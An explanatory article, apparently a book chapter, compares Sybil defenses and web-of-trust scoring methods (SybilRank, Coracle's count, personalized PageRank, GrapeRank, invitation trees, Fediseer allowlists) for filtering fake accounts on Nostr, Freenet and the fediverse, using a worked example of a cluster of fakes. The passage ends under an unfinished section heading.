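### Are attack edges really scarce?

SybilGuard relies on strong ties, which it distinguishes from the "friends" people make in online chat rooms. A follow on a public network can be a much weaker tie. Dev followed X1 because its profile looked real, but he might not have lent it money or given it his house keys.

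Software can also create attack edges by accident if it treats every follow as a mutual link. The thousand fakes that follow Ana would then create a thousand attack edges without her consent. To run SybilRank on a follow network, an operator would have to count only mutual follows, which discards much of the graph. The alternative is to use a method that accounts for the direction of each follow.

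*SoK*, a 2013 review of these defenses by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, examined how many attack edges an attacker needs to hide a large group of fakes. It first considered which features of a social graph are hard to imitate. An attacker can reproduce the usual distribution of friend counts without a single attack edge, and can keep the distances between accounts plausible with only one. The hardest feature to imitate was conductance, which measures how easily the graph splits into two parts.

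A group's ratio is the number of links leading out of the group divided by the sum of its members' friend counts. Conductance is the lowest ratio of any group whose sum is no more than half of the whole network's. A large cluster of fakes with few attack edges has a very low ratio, which is a sign that something is wrong.

In Alvisi and colleagues' test, the attacker made a fake copy of an entire network and then attempted as many links between the copy and the original as the original contained. One of the networks, a sample of 63,392 Facebook accounts, had a conductance of about 0.020 before the attack. When real users accepted 1% of the attempted links, the attacker got 8,119 attack edges and conductance fell to 0.005. When they accepted 10%, the attacker got 81,434 and conductance returned to 0.020. In the other three networks, conductance also fell at 1%, but at 10% it was higher than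 before the attack, and nearly double in one of them.

At the higher rate, each fake made about 13 attempts and won 1.3 real friends on average. The silent accounts on Post-X Society's trap server each followed about 36 others, so 13 attempts isn't much effort. Success depends on how readily people accept or follow back. Boshmaf reports that automated social engineering on Facebook could win more attack edges than there were fakes. If so, a limit of ten or twenty fakes per attack edge would not exclude any fakes.

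Fakes may also avoid forming a cluster. Cao and colleagues cite a study of the Chinese network RenRen in which 70% of the detected fakes had no links to other fakes. Such accounts are scattered among real people, so the software has no large group to cut off. Alvisi and colleagues concluded that the leading defenses were ineffective against these crude attacks when used alone. They found that methods based on random walks still worked if simple checks on other features of the graph caught the crude fakes first.

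Another response is to estimate which real people are likely to accept connections from fake accounts. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, which uses these predictions to make its ranking more robust, and reports that its precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. The predictions only had to be better than random guessing, which suggests that even rough information about who is likely to accept fakes is useful.

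### Do real people form one well-connected network?

A network is fast mixing if, after on the order of log n steps, the chance of finding a random walk on any particular link is nearly the same wherever the walk started. SybilGuard and SybilLimit need this so that real people's routes will meet. SybilRank's guarantee also assumes it, because trust has to reach most real people before the rounds stop.

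Yu and colleagues gave the first supporting evidence when they introduced SybilLimit. Routes of ten steps were enough on samples of Friendster and LiveJournal with about 900,000 accounts each, and 15 steps were enough on a co-authorship network of 106,000 researchers. But they had first removed accounts with fewer than five links. A random walk often takes longest to reach such accounts, so the remaining network probably mixed faster than the original.

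In 2010, Mohaisen, Yun and Kim tested the assumption on several social graphs in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*. They calculated a mathematical bound from each graph's structure, and they also started walks at sampled accounts and measured how long the walks took to spread out. They found that mixing took much longer than the designers of these defenses had assumed. In *Improving Social Network-based Sybil Defenses by Rewiring and Augmenting Social Graphs*, Mohaisen and Hollenbeck later linked fast mixing to having a single large core of closely connected accounts.

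Slow mixing can reduce the trust that leaks to fake accounts before the rounds stop, as Cao and colleagues point out, so it does not necessarily let more fakes in. It harms real people who are far from any seed, since trust may not reach them in time either.

SybilRank can work even if random walks spread somewhat slowly through the real part of the network, as long as they spread noticeably faster there than through the whole network. In Tuenti's 25 largest communities, Cao and colleagues compared walks that started from random users with walks from known fakes. The random users' walks mostly took fewer than 100 steps to spread out, while the fakes' walks took much longer. A hundred steps is several times log n, which is about 23 for a network of that size, but the gap between the two groups was wide enough for the ranking to work.

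None of these measurements shows how fast the follow graphs of Mastodon, Nostr or Bluesky mix. Mohaisen, Tran and colleagues warn in *On the Mixing Time of Directed Social Graphs and Security Implications* that researchers often convert directed graphs to undirected ones before testing them, which may change the mixing time.

A related problem is that these defenses can favor the trusted account's own community. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other defenses by converting each one's output into a ranking of accounts. They built an artificial network of two 256-account communities with only a few links between them, and chose one account to trust. The four rankings agreed most closely on which accounts belonged in the first 256 places, and most of those accounts were in the trusted account's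 community. The rankings agreed little on the order of accounts within either community.

Viswanath and colleagues concluded that all four defenses work by detecting the community around the trusted account, so a real person in a distant community can look just like a fake. If Ana's contacts are all Welsh gardeners, a Japanese astronomer with hundreds of real followers may rank no higher than X1000. Attackers can also do far more damage by aiming a few links at accounts near the trusted one.

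Cao and colleagues proposed putting seeds in every major community. They tested this on an artificial network with a central community and four others that had no direct links to one another, each with 2,000 accounts. Spreading 50 seeds across all five communities gave better results than putting them all in the central one. This works for a company that can map its communities and check people in each, but a Nostr user or the administrator of a small Mastodon server would find this difficult.

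Alvisi and colleagues doubt that any method can correctly judge everyone, because real networks seem to them to consist of many tight communities with loose connections between them. They recommend a more modest aim, in which each user builds a list of trustworthy accounts nearby, ranked by personalized PageRank, a score based on random walks that keep returning to the user. This could protect Ana's replies without establishing whether the Japanese astronomer is real.

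### Can attackers corrupt or target the seeds?

Trust that begins at a fake seed never has to cross an attack edge, so none of the limits apply to it. SybilRank reduces this risk by using many seeds. If trust is split equally among a hundred seeds and one is fake, only 1% of the trust starts there. SybilRank also lets the operator use any real account as a seed, which makes the seeds hard for an attacker to guess.

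If the attacker learns which accounts are seeds, even honest seeds become a weak point. Cao and colleagues simulated an attacker who aimed 200 attack edges at the real accounts nearest a seed. Every method they tested became less accurate. SybilRank held up best, but its accuracy also fell when the edges were very close to the seed, because trust reached the fakes in the first few rounds. The guarantee of about log n fakes per attack edge assumes that the edges are placed at random, so it does not cover this case.

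Ana can use her own account as a seed without trusting anyone else's selection, because she knows that she is real. Nearby attack edges are still a problem, though. SybilLimit's guarantee, for example, covers most real users but leaves out a small fraction, usually those close to attack edges.

### Why scores need a point of view

A theorem by Cheng and Friedman, which Prost recounts, shows that the simpler approach of calculating one score for everyone from the shape of the graph, without seeds, is not a secure defense. The theorem applies to every symmetric function, such as a follower count. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of links, so renaming the accounts would not change its results.

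The attacker can defeat a symmetric function by copying the whole network, with one fake account for each real account and one fake link for each real link. The most trusted real account then has a fake twin with the same pattern of links, so the function must give both the same score. The attacker needs no attack edges for this. Copying a network of a million people would take a million accounts, and generating that many keys on Nostr is trivial.

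Starting trust from a seed account distinguishes the real network from a copy of it. The attacker can copy Ana's account and all her contacts, but if the real Ana is the seed, her follows lead to the real Ben and Chloe. The copies receive no trust unless someone whom her trust reaches follows one of them. A seed is not enough by itself, because the simplest rule that Levien considered also starts from one, and a single attack edge defeats it.

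The theorem leaves open whose account should be the seed. Tuenti could choose seeds for everyone because it ran the whole network. On a decentralized network, whoever chose the seeds would gain some of the power of a central operator, and attackers would know which accounts to target. If each reader is their own seed, nobody has to agree on a shared list. The attacker also has to win links near each group of readers, because Dev's mistake can expose Ana to X1 without affecting someone who has no connection to Dev.

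Levien also moved in this direction. Advogato gave everyone the same answer, but *Attack Resistant Trust Metric Metadata HOWTO* (Levien, 2002) proposed a way to rate songs and other items from each user's own viewpoint. If Ana had rated a song herself, the system would use her rating. Otherwise it would average the confidence of the people she had certified and multiply the result by 0.85, so that opinions from people further from her in the graph counted for less.

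Personal scores require more computation, since each reader needs a separate set. They also depend heavily on whom the reader follows. Someone who joined yesterday and follows three people provides very little data for the calculation, so a newcomer like Farah may be poorly protected from fakes as well as invisible to others.

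## How are trust scores computed from follows?

Nostr users publish their follow lists as signed public records, so anyone can collect them and compute scores from any reader's viewpoint. Some methods in use are simple enough to run on a phone, while others cover hundreds of thousands of accounts.

A slightly larger graph shows how they differ. Suppose Ana follows ten people, including Ben and Chloe. Each of the ten follows 20 accounts that nobody else in the group follows, for a total of 200. Of these, 199 belong to real people, such as Dev, whom Chloe follows. The last is X1, a fake that Ben follows, believing it is real. X1 and 1,000 other fakes all follow one another and nobody else.

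### Friends of friends

The simplest rule gives an account a score of 1 if the user follows it or follows someone who does, and 0 otherwise. The user sees only the accounts that score 1. Nostr apps including Amethyst, Damus and Coracle filter by the follow graph on the user's own device, according to *Web of Trust*, an overview from OpenSats, a nonprofit that funds open-source software.

X1 gets the same score as Dev because Ben follows it. The other 1,000 fakes are three steps away and stay hidden.

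The rule depends heavily on how carefully Ana's contacts choose whom to follow. If Ben followed back everyone who followed him, all 1,001 fakes could follow him and be two steps from Ana by the evening.

### Coracle's count

Coracle also looks two steps out, but it counts how many of Ana's contacts agree. Hillebrand, in *Trust Without Ceremonies*, describes its score as the number of people you follow who follow the account, reduced by the number who have muted it:

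score(*v*) = (people Ana follows who follow *v*) − (people Ana follows who mute *v*)

Dev and X1 both score 1, and the other fakes score 0. If Chloe notices that X1 is fake and mutes it, X1's score also drops to 0. Ana could instead require a score of at least 2, which would hide X1 but also Dev and the other 198 real people who score 1.

The thousand fakes can't raise X1's score by following it, because Ana follows none of them. To reach a score of 2, X1 has to trick a second person Ana follows into following it. Hillebrand calls the method "crude but effective". Its main weakness is that it counts every contact's follow equally, whether that contact follows 20 accounts or 5,000. It also can't distinguish X1000 from a real person three steps away from Ana, since both score 0.

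### Personalized PageRank

PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, models a person who moves from page to page by clicking links at random. In a survey of its applications, Gleich (2014) distinguishes global rankings from localized ones, which focus on the part of a graph around a chosen target. Personalized PageRank is localized.

On Nostr, the walk starts at Ana's account and moves along follows. At each step it continues with a fixed probability, and otherwise it goes back to Ana and starts again. The usual default is 0.85, as in TigerGraph's *Personalized PageRank*, the manual for a graph database. An account's score is the share of all visits that it receives:

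P(*v*) = 0.15 × s(*v*) + 0.85 × the sum, over all accounts *u* that follow *v*, of P(*u*) / f(*u*)

Here s(*v*) is 1 for Ana and 0 for everyone else, and f(*u*) is the number of accounts that *u* follows. Dividing by f(*u*) means that people who follow many accounts pass less trust to each.

If nobody in the example follows Ana back, her own score is 15%. She splits 85% of that equally among her ten contacts, so Ben and Chloe get about 1.3% each. Chloe splits 85% of her score equally among 20 accounts, including Dev, who gets 0.054%.

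X1 receives the same 0.054% from Ben, but the total for all 1,001 fakes matters more. A walk enters their group with probability 0.85 × 1/10 × 0.85 × 1/20, or about 0.36%, and can't leave until it restarts, because the fakes follow only one another. A walk that has just reached X1 makes as many further visits on average before it restarts as a walk that has just started at Ana, so the group's share of all visits is also about 0.36%, and another million fakes would not increase it.

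The operator can still choose how to divide the 0.36%. If all the fakes follow one another, X1 keeps about 0.054% and each of the others gets about 0.0003%, less than a hundredth of Dev's score. But suppose X1 and X2 follow only each other. A walk that reaches X1 then bounces between the two until it restarts, and X1's score becomes

0.054% × (1 + 0.85² + 0.85⁴ + …) = 0.054% / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.195%

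That is about 3.6 times Dev's score, which puts X1 above every real friend of a friend in the example. Real people also follow one another back, so the advantage would normally be smaller. A service can remove most of it by ending a walk as soon as it revisits an account.

With a cutoff, the group's 0.36% limits how many fakes can stay visible. If Ana's app hides everyone who scores below 0.01%, that limit is 36, because 37 fakes would need more than the group's total. A cutoff of 0.001% would allow up to 361. But the 0.01% cutoff would also hide real people three steps from Ana. For example, someone whom only Dev follows gets about 0.0023% if Dev follows 20 accounts.

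The damage also depends on who makes the mistake. If Ben followed 5,000 accounts, the fakes' total would fall to about 0.0014%. If Ana herself followed X1 as one of her ten, their total would rise to 8.5%.

Vertex, launched in February 2025, runs this calculation for app developers. According to *Introducing Vertex*, by its co-founder pippellia (2025), the service can check an account's reputation, recommend accounts to follow, and sort replies or search results by their authors' reputations. Its published code collects follow lists and estimates PageRank by the Monte Carlo method, simulating many walks and counting where they go. Of 10,000 walks from Ana, about 36 would reach the fakes.

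Pippellia sees two advantages in this score over Coracle's count. The weight of a follow depends on the follower's own score and the length of their follow list, so a follow from someone who follows 5,000 accounts counts for less than one from an equally well-ranked person who follows 500. The score also covers everyone the reader is connected to, although it favors those nearby. This makes it useful for recommendations, since Ana already knows most of the people one step away.

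### GrapeRank

David Strayhorn, who posts on Nostr as straycat, designed GrapeRank to use signals besides follows and to avoid simply ranking people by popularity. It treats every follow or mute as a vote on whether an account is genuine. According to a post he wrote under the name david, a follow counts as 1, a mute counts as 0, and the voter's influence determines the vote's weight.

The average is the total weight of the follows divided by the total weight of all the votes. An account with follows and no mutes therefore has an average of 1, even if only one person follows it. To allow for this, GrapeRank multiplies the average by a certainty that depends on how much evidence there is:

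certainty = 1 − e^(−*k* × total weight)

influence = average × certainty

The setting *k* determines how quickly certainty rises toward 100%. An early description, *The Pretty Good way to calculate a user's influence* (prettyGood, 2024), compares this to product ratings. Most shoppers trust a four-star average from 100 reviews more than one from a single review, but going from 100 reviews to 200 makes little difference. A celebrity with a million followers therefore gains little over someone with a hundred trusted followers.

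The calculation has to run in rounds, because each person's influence depends on other people's. Ana's influence stays fixed at 1 and everyone else's starts at 0. A thousand bots that follow a fake account add nothing to its influence while their own influence is zero.

The current GrapeRank library still scores a follow as 1 and a mute as 0. It also accepts reports, which it weights by type, and can use payments or other signals. Two settings, attenuation and rigor, both default to 0.5. Attenuation reduces influence with each step away from the reader, and rigor controls how much evidence an account needs. In the podcast *Say WoT?*, Strayhorn said that at high rigor a reader might ignore anyone with fewer than 100 trusted followers, while at low rigor two would be enough. Low rigor therefore helps newcomers like Farah as soon as a couple of people follow them.

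For this example, assume that a total weight of 1 gives 50% certainty and that votes from everyone except Ana count at half the voter's influence. Ana's follow gives Ben a total weight of 1 and an influence of 0.5. Chloe also has an influence of 0.5, so her follow of Dev has a weight of 0.25, which gives him an influence of about 0.16. Ben's follow gives X1 the same influence.

In the next round, X1's follow raises the influence of each of the other 1,000 fakes to about 0.05. But the fakes all follow X1 and one another, and a thousand follows with a weight of about 0.027 each add up to 27, enough for a certainty of almost 100%. One round later, all 1,001 fakes have an influence of nearly 1, twice Ben's.

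The four methods give these results:

| Method | Ben | Dev | X1 | Each of the other 1,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of friends | Shown | Shown | Shown | Hidden |
| Coracle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Personalized PageRank | 1.3% | 0.054% | 0.054% | 0.0003% |
| GrapeRank | 0.50 | 0.16 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

(Ben scores 0 on Coracle's count because none of Ana's other contacts follows him. This hardly matters, since she follows him herself.)

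The example makes GrapeRank look somewhat worse than it is, since Ben and Dev have only one follower each. Strayhorn said that an account with 100 trusted followers might score 98 out of 100, so well-connected real people would score as high as the fakes. But giving follows less weight, as his service does, would not solve the problem. If each follow counted for a tenth as much, Ben's score would drop to about 0.07 and the fakes would still score near 1.

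Personalized PageRank scores always add up to 100%, so the fakes can only divide the share that Ben passes to them. Advogato also had a fixed supply of trust. GrapeRank's scores have no fixed total, so X1 can follow a thousand accounts and give each a full-weight vote, and they can do the same for X1. This has happened on Nostr, where bots that followed one another got high scores from GrapeRank and low ones from personalized PageRank. Stricter settings lowered the bots' scores, but also nearly everyone else's.

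pippellia has criticized GrapeRank on related grounds. On a graph of real scores, accounts two and three steps from the reader covered the whole range of values, which suggested that distance hardly matters. Distance is something readers can change by following and unfollowing people, so pippellia considers this a serious loss of control. With personalized PageRank, scores tend to fall as distance increases.

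The same post raises the question of whether GrapeRank's scores always converge. PageRank is linear, so matrix algebra can solve it exactly, whereas GrapeRank is nonlinear and has to be computed in repeated rounds, as straycat (2024) acknowledged when proposing the name. With follows alone, the scores do converge, because influence starts at zero, never falls from one round to the next, and can't exceed 1. That argument fails once mutes count, because a rise in one person's influence can then lower someone else's.

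Strayhorn said on the podcast that a score of 95 means 95% confidence that an account is not a bad actor. That figure comes from a curve whose steepness someone chose, not from a measured error rate, so changing the rigor setting would change the score without any new evidence about the account. No published test has measured how many accounts with a score of 95 are fake.

### How services publish scores

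A friends-of-friends filter needs only the follow lists of Ana's contacts. GrapeRank and personalized PageRank need far more data. Wikifreedia's *Influence Score*, an article on GrapeRank's main score, lists the amount of computation as the score's main disadvantage, because a service usually has to calculate the results in advance. Ana's app then needs a way to retrieve them.

*NIP-85 Trusted Assertions* defines a common format in which a service publishes a signed record for each account it scores. The record contains the account's public key and the result, such as a rank of 89 on a scale from 0 to 100. Other fields can hold the number of followers, reports received or payments sent. Ana publishes a record that names the services she trusts for each kind of result and the relays where her app can find their records. She can encrypt this list to keep her choices private.

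Vitor Pamplona wrote the specification and also develops Amethyst, an app that displays these scores under profile pictures. In *Say WoT?* he said that Amethyst neither computes scores nor suggests a service. Many people saw no scores after the update, he said, because users have to find a service themselves and sign up on its website. Strayhorn estimated that 30 or 40 people had published scores through Brainstorm, the service that his company NosFabrica was building around GrapeRank. Bitcoin Park's *Weaving the Fabric of Nostr* (2026) reported in February that the specification had recently joined Nostr's official collection and that Brainstorm's scores were live in Amethyst and on the site NostrHub.

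The main benefit of a shared format is that Ana can choose the scoring method once and see the same score in every app. Without one, straycat points out in *Separation of Trust and Client*, if Ben's score is 89 in one app and 74 in another, Ana can't tell whether the apps used different data, formulas or settings.

Hillebrand reports two reasons why Vertex decided not to publish its results this way. First, published scores are meant for a general audience, but how trustworthy an account is depends on who is asking. Second, an app must already know an account's key to look up its score, so the format doesn't help Ana find good accounts she has never heard of.

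The specification largely answers the objection about personal scores by requiring a service to use a separate signing key for each user when scores depend on that user's viewpoint. Ana's scores and Chloe's can therefore be stored on the same relay. Brainstorm already works like this. But publishing everyone's scores takes a lot of space. According to the *Web of Trust (WoT) Data Model Specification for Neo4j* from ORLY, relay software that follows Brainstorm's design, such a system typically tracks about 300,000 accounts. If 10,000 readers each wanted personal scores for all of them, the service would have to sign and store three billion records, most of which nobody would read. Vertex instead computes only what an app requests.

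Personal scores also require a service that offers them. Relatr is open-source scoring software that combines distance in the follow graph with checks on the profile, such as whether it has a working Lightning address for receiving payments. OpenSats notes that each copy of Relatr computes scores from the viewpoint of one chosen account. Someone who relies on another person's copy therefore sees that person's view of the network, which is what Vertex objects to. Running their own copy avoids this, but Pamplona regards that as a job for developers and others who can maintain a server.

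The objection about finding unknown accounts is harder to answer. An app could download all of a service's scores for Ana and look for high ones among people she doesn't follow, but with 300,000 records this would be slow on a phone. Search is harder still, since nobody can publish answers to every possible query in advance. DVMCP, in *Trusted Assertions in Relatr*, says this is why Relatr both publishes scores and answers live requests. Published scores are easy to store and remain available when the service is offline, while live requests suit searches and questions that need a fresh answer. Apps seem to have little reason to choose only one.

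Under both arrangements, Ana relies on someone else to calculate the scores. Pamplona acknowledged that users can't download enough data to check them, though he hoped apps would show the results of several services side by side so that odd ones would stand out. Vertex signs its answers, which proves that nobody altered them in transit but not that Vertex calculated them correctly. Strayhorn suggested that a phone could occasionally run the calculation itself to catch a service that returns false scores.

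### Are these "social credit" scores?

When numbers appeared under profile pictures, some Nostr users compared them to a social credit system. Derek Ross, a developer and self-described moderate skeptic, raised this comparison with Strayhorn on the podcast. Strayhorn replied that the difference is who controls the score. A government or large company gives each person one score that applies everywhere, but on Nostr, Ana and Chloe can see different numbers for Ben, and each can change how her number is calculated.

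Despite the dispute over the format, pippellia of Vertex agrees with him that reputation should always depend on a point of view, and calls a global score a cousin of China's social credit system.

Strayhorn's defense is weaker than it sounds, because he also reported that people who use the same algorithm and settings get almost the same score for a given account. He welcomed this as a way for people to agree without being forced to. The scores are similar because GrapeRank's certainty curve brings everyone with enough trusted followers close to the maximum. But if most people keep the default settings, an account that scores near zero for one of them will score near zero for nearly all of them. The account's owner would then have little reason to care that each reader had technically chosen the score.

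### What does a follow mean?

All these methods treat a follow as evidence that an account is genuine, but people don't usually follow someone in order to certify them. The term "web of trust" comes from PGP, an encryption program from the early 1990s that let users sign one another's keys to confirm who owned them. This often meant meeting in person and checking identity documents. Hillebrand argues that PGP's web of trust failed because it asked people to perform a separate ritual, and that Nostr succeeds by using the follows people already make.

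On the podcast Trust Revolution, pippellia added that follow lists stay up to date because people have a selfish reason to maintain them. Nobody gained much from withdrawing an old PGP signature. But if Dev's account is stolen and starts posting scams, Chloe will unfollow it to keep them out of her feed. Such unfollows would eventually lower the scores of hijacked accounts like those at TechHub, though only after their followers had seen the spam.

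People who maintain their follow lists don't necessarily trust everyone on them. pippellia prefers to say that a follow gives someone attention, and mentions Bitcoin supporters who follow Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the rival currency Ethereum, just to mock him. On this view, Chloe's follow of Dev means only that she doesn't consider him a spammer. That is enough for filtering replies, but not for deciding whether to believe his medical advice. It also means that an impostor or an entertaining bot can earn a high score just by convincing people that it is worth reading.

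Personalized PageRank, as pippellia describes it, measures how likely a random walk is to reach an account, which reflects both distance and the number of paths leading there. The meaning of the score depends on why people made the links. People follow others for many reasons, including work and popularity, and the formula can't correct for this. The same calculation could use other links, such as zaps, the small Bitcoin payments that Nostr users send one another. pippellia thinks the result would then be closer to a measure of value.

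Ross would rather base his own scores on zaps and comments than on follows. A zap costs money, so it is harder to fake than a follow, but an operator can send zaps between fake accounts and lose only the fees. Zaps, like follows, should therefore count only when they come from someone the reader already trusts, directly or through others. Comments are riskier because people often reply to spam to complain about it.

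### How can people abuse mutes and reports?

Negative signals such as mutes could correct mistakes like Ben's, but they also give attackers a way to hurt real people. A mute is even more ambiguous than a follow. Chloe may mute a friend who posts forty times a day or a stranger whose politics she dislikes, and the software will count both mutes as evidence of a bot.

Coracle's count limits the damage because only Ana's contacts can subtract points, so the thousand fakes could all mute Dev without changing his score. However, Dev has only one point, so a mute from any of Ana's ten contacts would reduce his score to zero, the same as a stranger's. Personalized PageRank avoids the problem by ignoring mutes when it runs on follows, but this also means that Chloe can't use a mute to warn Ana about X1.

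In GrapeRank, anyone with influence can vote against anyone else. Suppose the 1,001 fakes have reached an influence of nearly 1, as in the example, and then mute Ben. Ana's follow gives him one vote of weight 1, while the mutes have a total weight of about 500. His average drops to about 0.2%, and his influence drops with it. Ben's follow now counts for almost nothing, but the fakes keep their scores because they support one another. If Ben unfollowed X1, the fakes would fall back to zero only if the service recalculated from the beginning instead of from its previous results.

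Chloe and Ana's other contacts couldn't undo this by muting the fakes. Nine mutes with a weight of 0.25 each would hardly affect an account with a thousand fake votes in its favor.

Reports carry more weight than follows because, Strayhorn argues, people follow others fairly indiscriminately but usually mean it when they report someone. In his example, an impersonator with 100 trusted followers would drop to a score of zero after ten trusted people reported the account. If reports were simply votes of 0, each would have to weigh 90 times as much as a follow just to bring the average down to 10%. Such a large weight would help remove impersonators quickly, but it would give any ten trusted people the same power over other users, even if they were acting on a feud or an attacker had hijacked their accounts.

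ORLY's specification keeps only the latest report of each type from one person about another, so filing the same complaint fifty times has no more effect than filing it once. One person could still report Dev for spam, impersonation and malware, and have all three reports on record.

Strayhorn also suggested an alarm for urgent cases. If ten trusted accounts reported a highly trusted user as an impostor, the service would immediately recalculate that user's score for everyone and publish the result. This would help if someone had stolen the account, but it would spread a false accusation just as fast. The accused user would then have to persuade the reporters to withdraw it or wait for enough new votes to outweigh theirs.

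## Who applies the filter, and to what?

A trust score has no effect until software acts on it, and the effect depends on where that software runs. Suppose each of the 1,001 fakes sends Ana a hundred replies in one day. If her app applies a friends-of-friends filter, she sees only the hundred from X1. But relays have stored all 100,100, and her phone may have downloaded most of them before hiding them. If a relay applies the same filter, it never stores the other 100,000, which saves resources and protects everyone who reads from it. But the relay also rejects Farah's posts, so she is missing for all its readers, not just Ana. An indexer such as Bluesky's App View filters posts after collecting them, for everyone whose app depends on it.

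On Nostr, apps do much of the filtering. In a post about combining layers of defense, Five (2026) argues that relays have to stop basic spam because apps can realistically filter posts only after downloading them. An app can ask a relay for posts by named authors only, but a list of everyone two steps away in the reader's follow graph may be too long to send. In Five's plan, the app then hides posts from everyone outside that graph, with a switch to show them. Readers who want more than this can opt in to a scoring service, ideally after seeing which ones their closest contacts use.

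### Relays that check the follow graph

bitvora's *WoT Relay* is a program for people who want to run a relay of this kind. The owner's account is the seed, and the relay stores posts by people the owner follows and by people they follow. By default an author also needs at least three followers, presumably counted within that circle, since X1 could otherwise qualify with the help of any three fakes. If Ana owned the relay, this rule would keep X1 out. It would also keep out Dev and the other 198 real people whom only one of her contacts follows.

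The relay recalculates its web of trust every 24 hours, so a newly followed author may have to wait a day to get in. The owner can also list accounts whose follows the relay should ignore, which the settings describe as those "who follow too many bots and ruin the WoT". Ana could put Ben on this list and still read him, but his follows would no longer affect who gets in.

ContextVM's *wotrlay* gives unknown authors a small allowance instead of refusing them. It fetches each author's score, from 0 to 1, from an outside service. By default, an author with a score of 0 may publish one short text note a day, an author below 0.5 up to 100, and anyone else 10,000 posts of any type. Farah could therefore post an introduction. But each key gets its own allowance and Nostr keys are free, so an attacker with a million keys could publish a million notes a day. The relay-wide limit in the documentation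 applies to score lookups, not to posts. The relay also treats an author's score as 0 until it has fetched the real one, so when the service is down, a respected author who is new to the relay gets the same allowance as Farah.

How much a relay's refusal matters depends on which relays Ana's app reads. Kleppmann and colleagues point out that two Nostr users can talk only if they share at least one relay. If Ana reads replies from four relays and one of them accepts everything, both the flood and Farah's replies reach her through that one. A strict relay saves its own disk space regardless, but it protects Ana only if she avoids the lax ones.

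### Pyramid's invitation tree

fiatjaf, in *pyramid*, describes a Nostr relay that runs on invitations. Only members can publish on the main relay. Each may invite a limited number of others and is responsible for everyone who joins through them, including people further down the tree. Members can expel any of their own descendants, and the administrator at the root can drop entire branches, according to OpenSats.

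Suppose the limit is five invitations and Ben invites X1. X1 can bring in five fakes, who can bring in 25 more, and so on. After five rounds the branch contains 3,906 fakes, including X1, so the limit slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The invitation tree protects better because the relay logs who invited whom, and the administrator can remove all 3,906 accounts by dropping X1. On a follow graph, a moderator would first have to work out which accounts belonged together.

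Dropping a branch also removes any real people in it. Pyramid therefore lets a member have several inviters, so no single inviter can remove them on a whim. A fake account can get the same protection if it persuades someone in another branch to invite it too.

Outsiders reach members through a separate inbox, which accepts only accounts within two steps of the members in the follow graph. Which strangers get through therefore still depends on follows, and each new member expands the set of accepted accounts. A ban in the inbox can invalidate an account's social graph along with the account, which would block X1 and its thousand friends together.

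LezKoma has released a similar relay, khatru-tribe, which stores newcomers' posts as soon as they join by invitation. This would help Farah if she knew a member.

### Filtering before anything is copied

A relay can refuse a post only after someone has sent it. In Secure Scuttlebutt, an older peer-to-peer network, data moves only when a user's device asks for it. By default, Ana's device never downloads posts from accounts more than three steps away from her. Optional servers called pubs hold messages for people who are offline. A thousand fake accounts that no real person follows take up some of their operator's disk space but use almost none of anyone else's resources.

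However, a three-step limit is generous. X1 is two steps from Ana and the other fakes are three, so her device would download and store the posts of all 1,001 fakes. The devices of Ben's other followers would do the same.

Freenet, an anonymous publishing network now called Hyphanet, has more need to filter early because its bandwidth is scarce. The software has to reject spam before downloading it, which rules out any filter that reads the text. The documentation for Freenet's web-of-trust plugin explains that attackers who cannot censor something will try to drown it in spam. Nobody can block them by internet address, because everyone is anonymous. Developers had seen such an attack on Frost, an older Freenet forum, where spammers filled every board for several months, as Arne Babenhauserheide recounts in *The Hyphanet Web of Trust keeps communication friendly with actual anonymity*.

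The plugin lets users publish positive or negative ratings of one another. Ana's software adds up the ratings of each account, giving more weight to those from people closer to her, and downloads nothing from an account whose total is negative. Her own rating overrides the total. Replying to someone without marking them as a spammer counts as a positive rating, so most people never have to rate anyone deliberately.

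Freenet uses introduction puzzles to help newcomers, whom nobody has rated yet. Existing users publish CAPTCHAs, and a newcomer who solves some of them becomes visible to a few people. If one of those people replies, the newcomer becomes visible to others. This would give Farah a way to join without already knowing anyone.

Freenet's puzzle-based introductions sometimes worked badly. Toseland (2012) complained on the Freenet developers' mailing list that newcomers were solving 20 puzzles, colliding with other people's solutions, and remaining invisible for days. Attackers had an easier time because Freenet allowed repeated guesses, so software that could read all but one letter of a puzzle could submit every possibility for the missing one. Toseland proposed puzzles that would introduce a newcomer to a whole forum at once, but saw that a group of regular posters could block newcomers by using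 up their own puzzles. The plan also assumed that CAPTCHAs were expensive to solve, which Toseland said was already false in 2012.

Babenhauserheide comes closest to comparing results. For about a decade, Freenet had three discussion systems at once: Frost with no web of trust, FMS with moderators chosen by each user, and Sone with ratings that spread through the graph. Frost was full of insults and spam, while discussions on the other two were friendly even between people with opposed politics. The same spammers could presumably have attacked all three, so the contrast suggests that the trust systems helped. But this is an advocate's impression, without counts, and people who disliked insults had good reason to leave Frost for the other two.

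### When servers vouch for servers

Fediverse administrators often filter whole servers, usually with a denylist, which is a list of servers to refuse. IFTAS used one at the end of the October 2024 attack. Sharing a denylist saves other administrators from investigating the same servers. Any server not on the list gets through, so denylists cause little trouble for honest newcomers, but they also admit servers that attackers have just set up. A denylist protects only the servers that apply it, and IFTAS estimated that very few servers applied one in the case of Portal Kombat.

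An allowlist refuses every server not on it. This blocks new spam servers, however many there are, but also cuts off honest new servers until someone notices them. dbzer0's *Fediseer* introduced a way to build an allowlist from vouching, first for Lemmy, a fediverse program for link-sharing communities. A server appears on the default list only after the root server, or another server that already has a guarantee, guarantees it. Administrators can export the list and load it into Lemmy. They can also publish endorsements and censures, which express approval or disapproval of a server, according to Fediseer's description on the CoSocial site. dbzer0's *Fediseer Streamlining* explains that a server can receive a guarantee before its administrators have heard of Fediseer, and that they then get a message about it.

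Like the simplest rule Levien considered, this rule accepts any server at the end of an unbroken chain of guarantees. One careless guarantee can admit an attacker's server, which can then guarantee others.

dbzer0 later proposed a less rigid arrangement in *Can we improve the Fediverse Allow-List Model?* Administrators of some servers, called Feelers, would keep up-to-date lists of servers they endorse. Servers with allowlists would subscribe to the Feelers they trusted and add or remove entries as they liked. An honest new server would then need to impress one Feeler instead of writing to every administrator separately.

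### Why a trusted server can still host fake accounts

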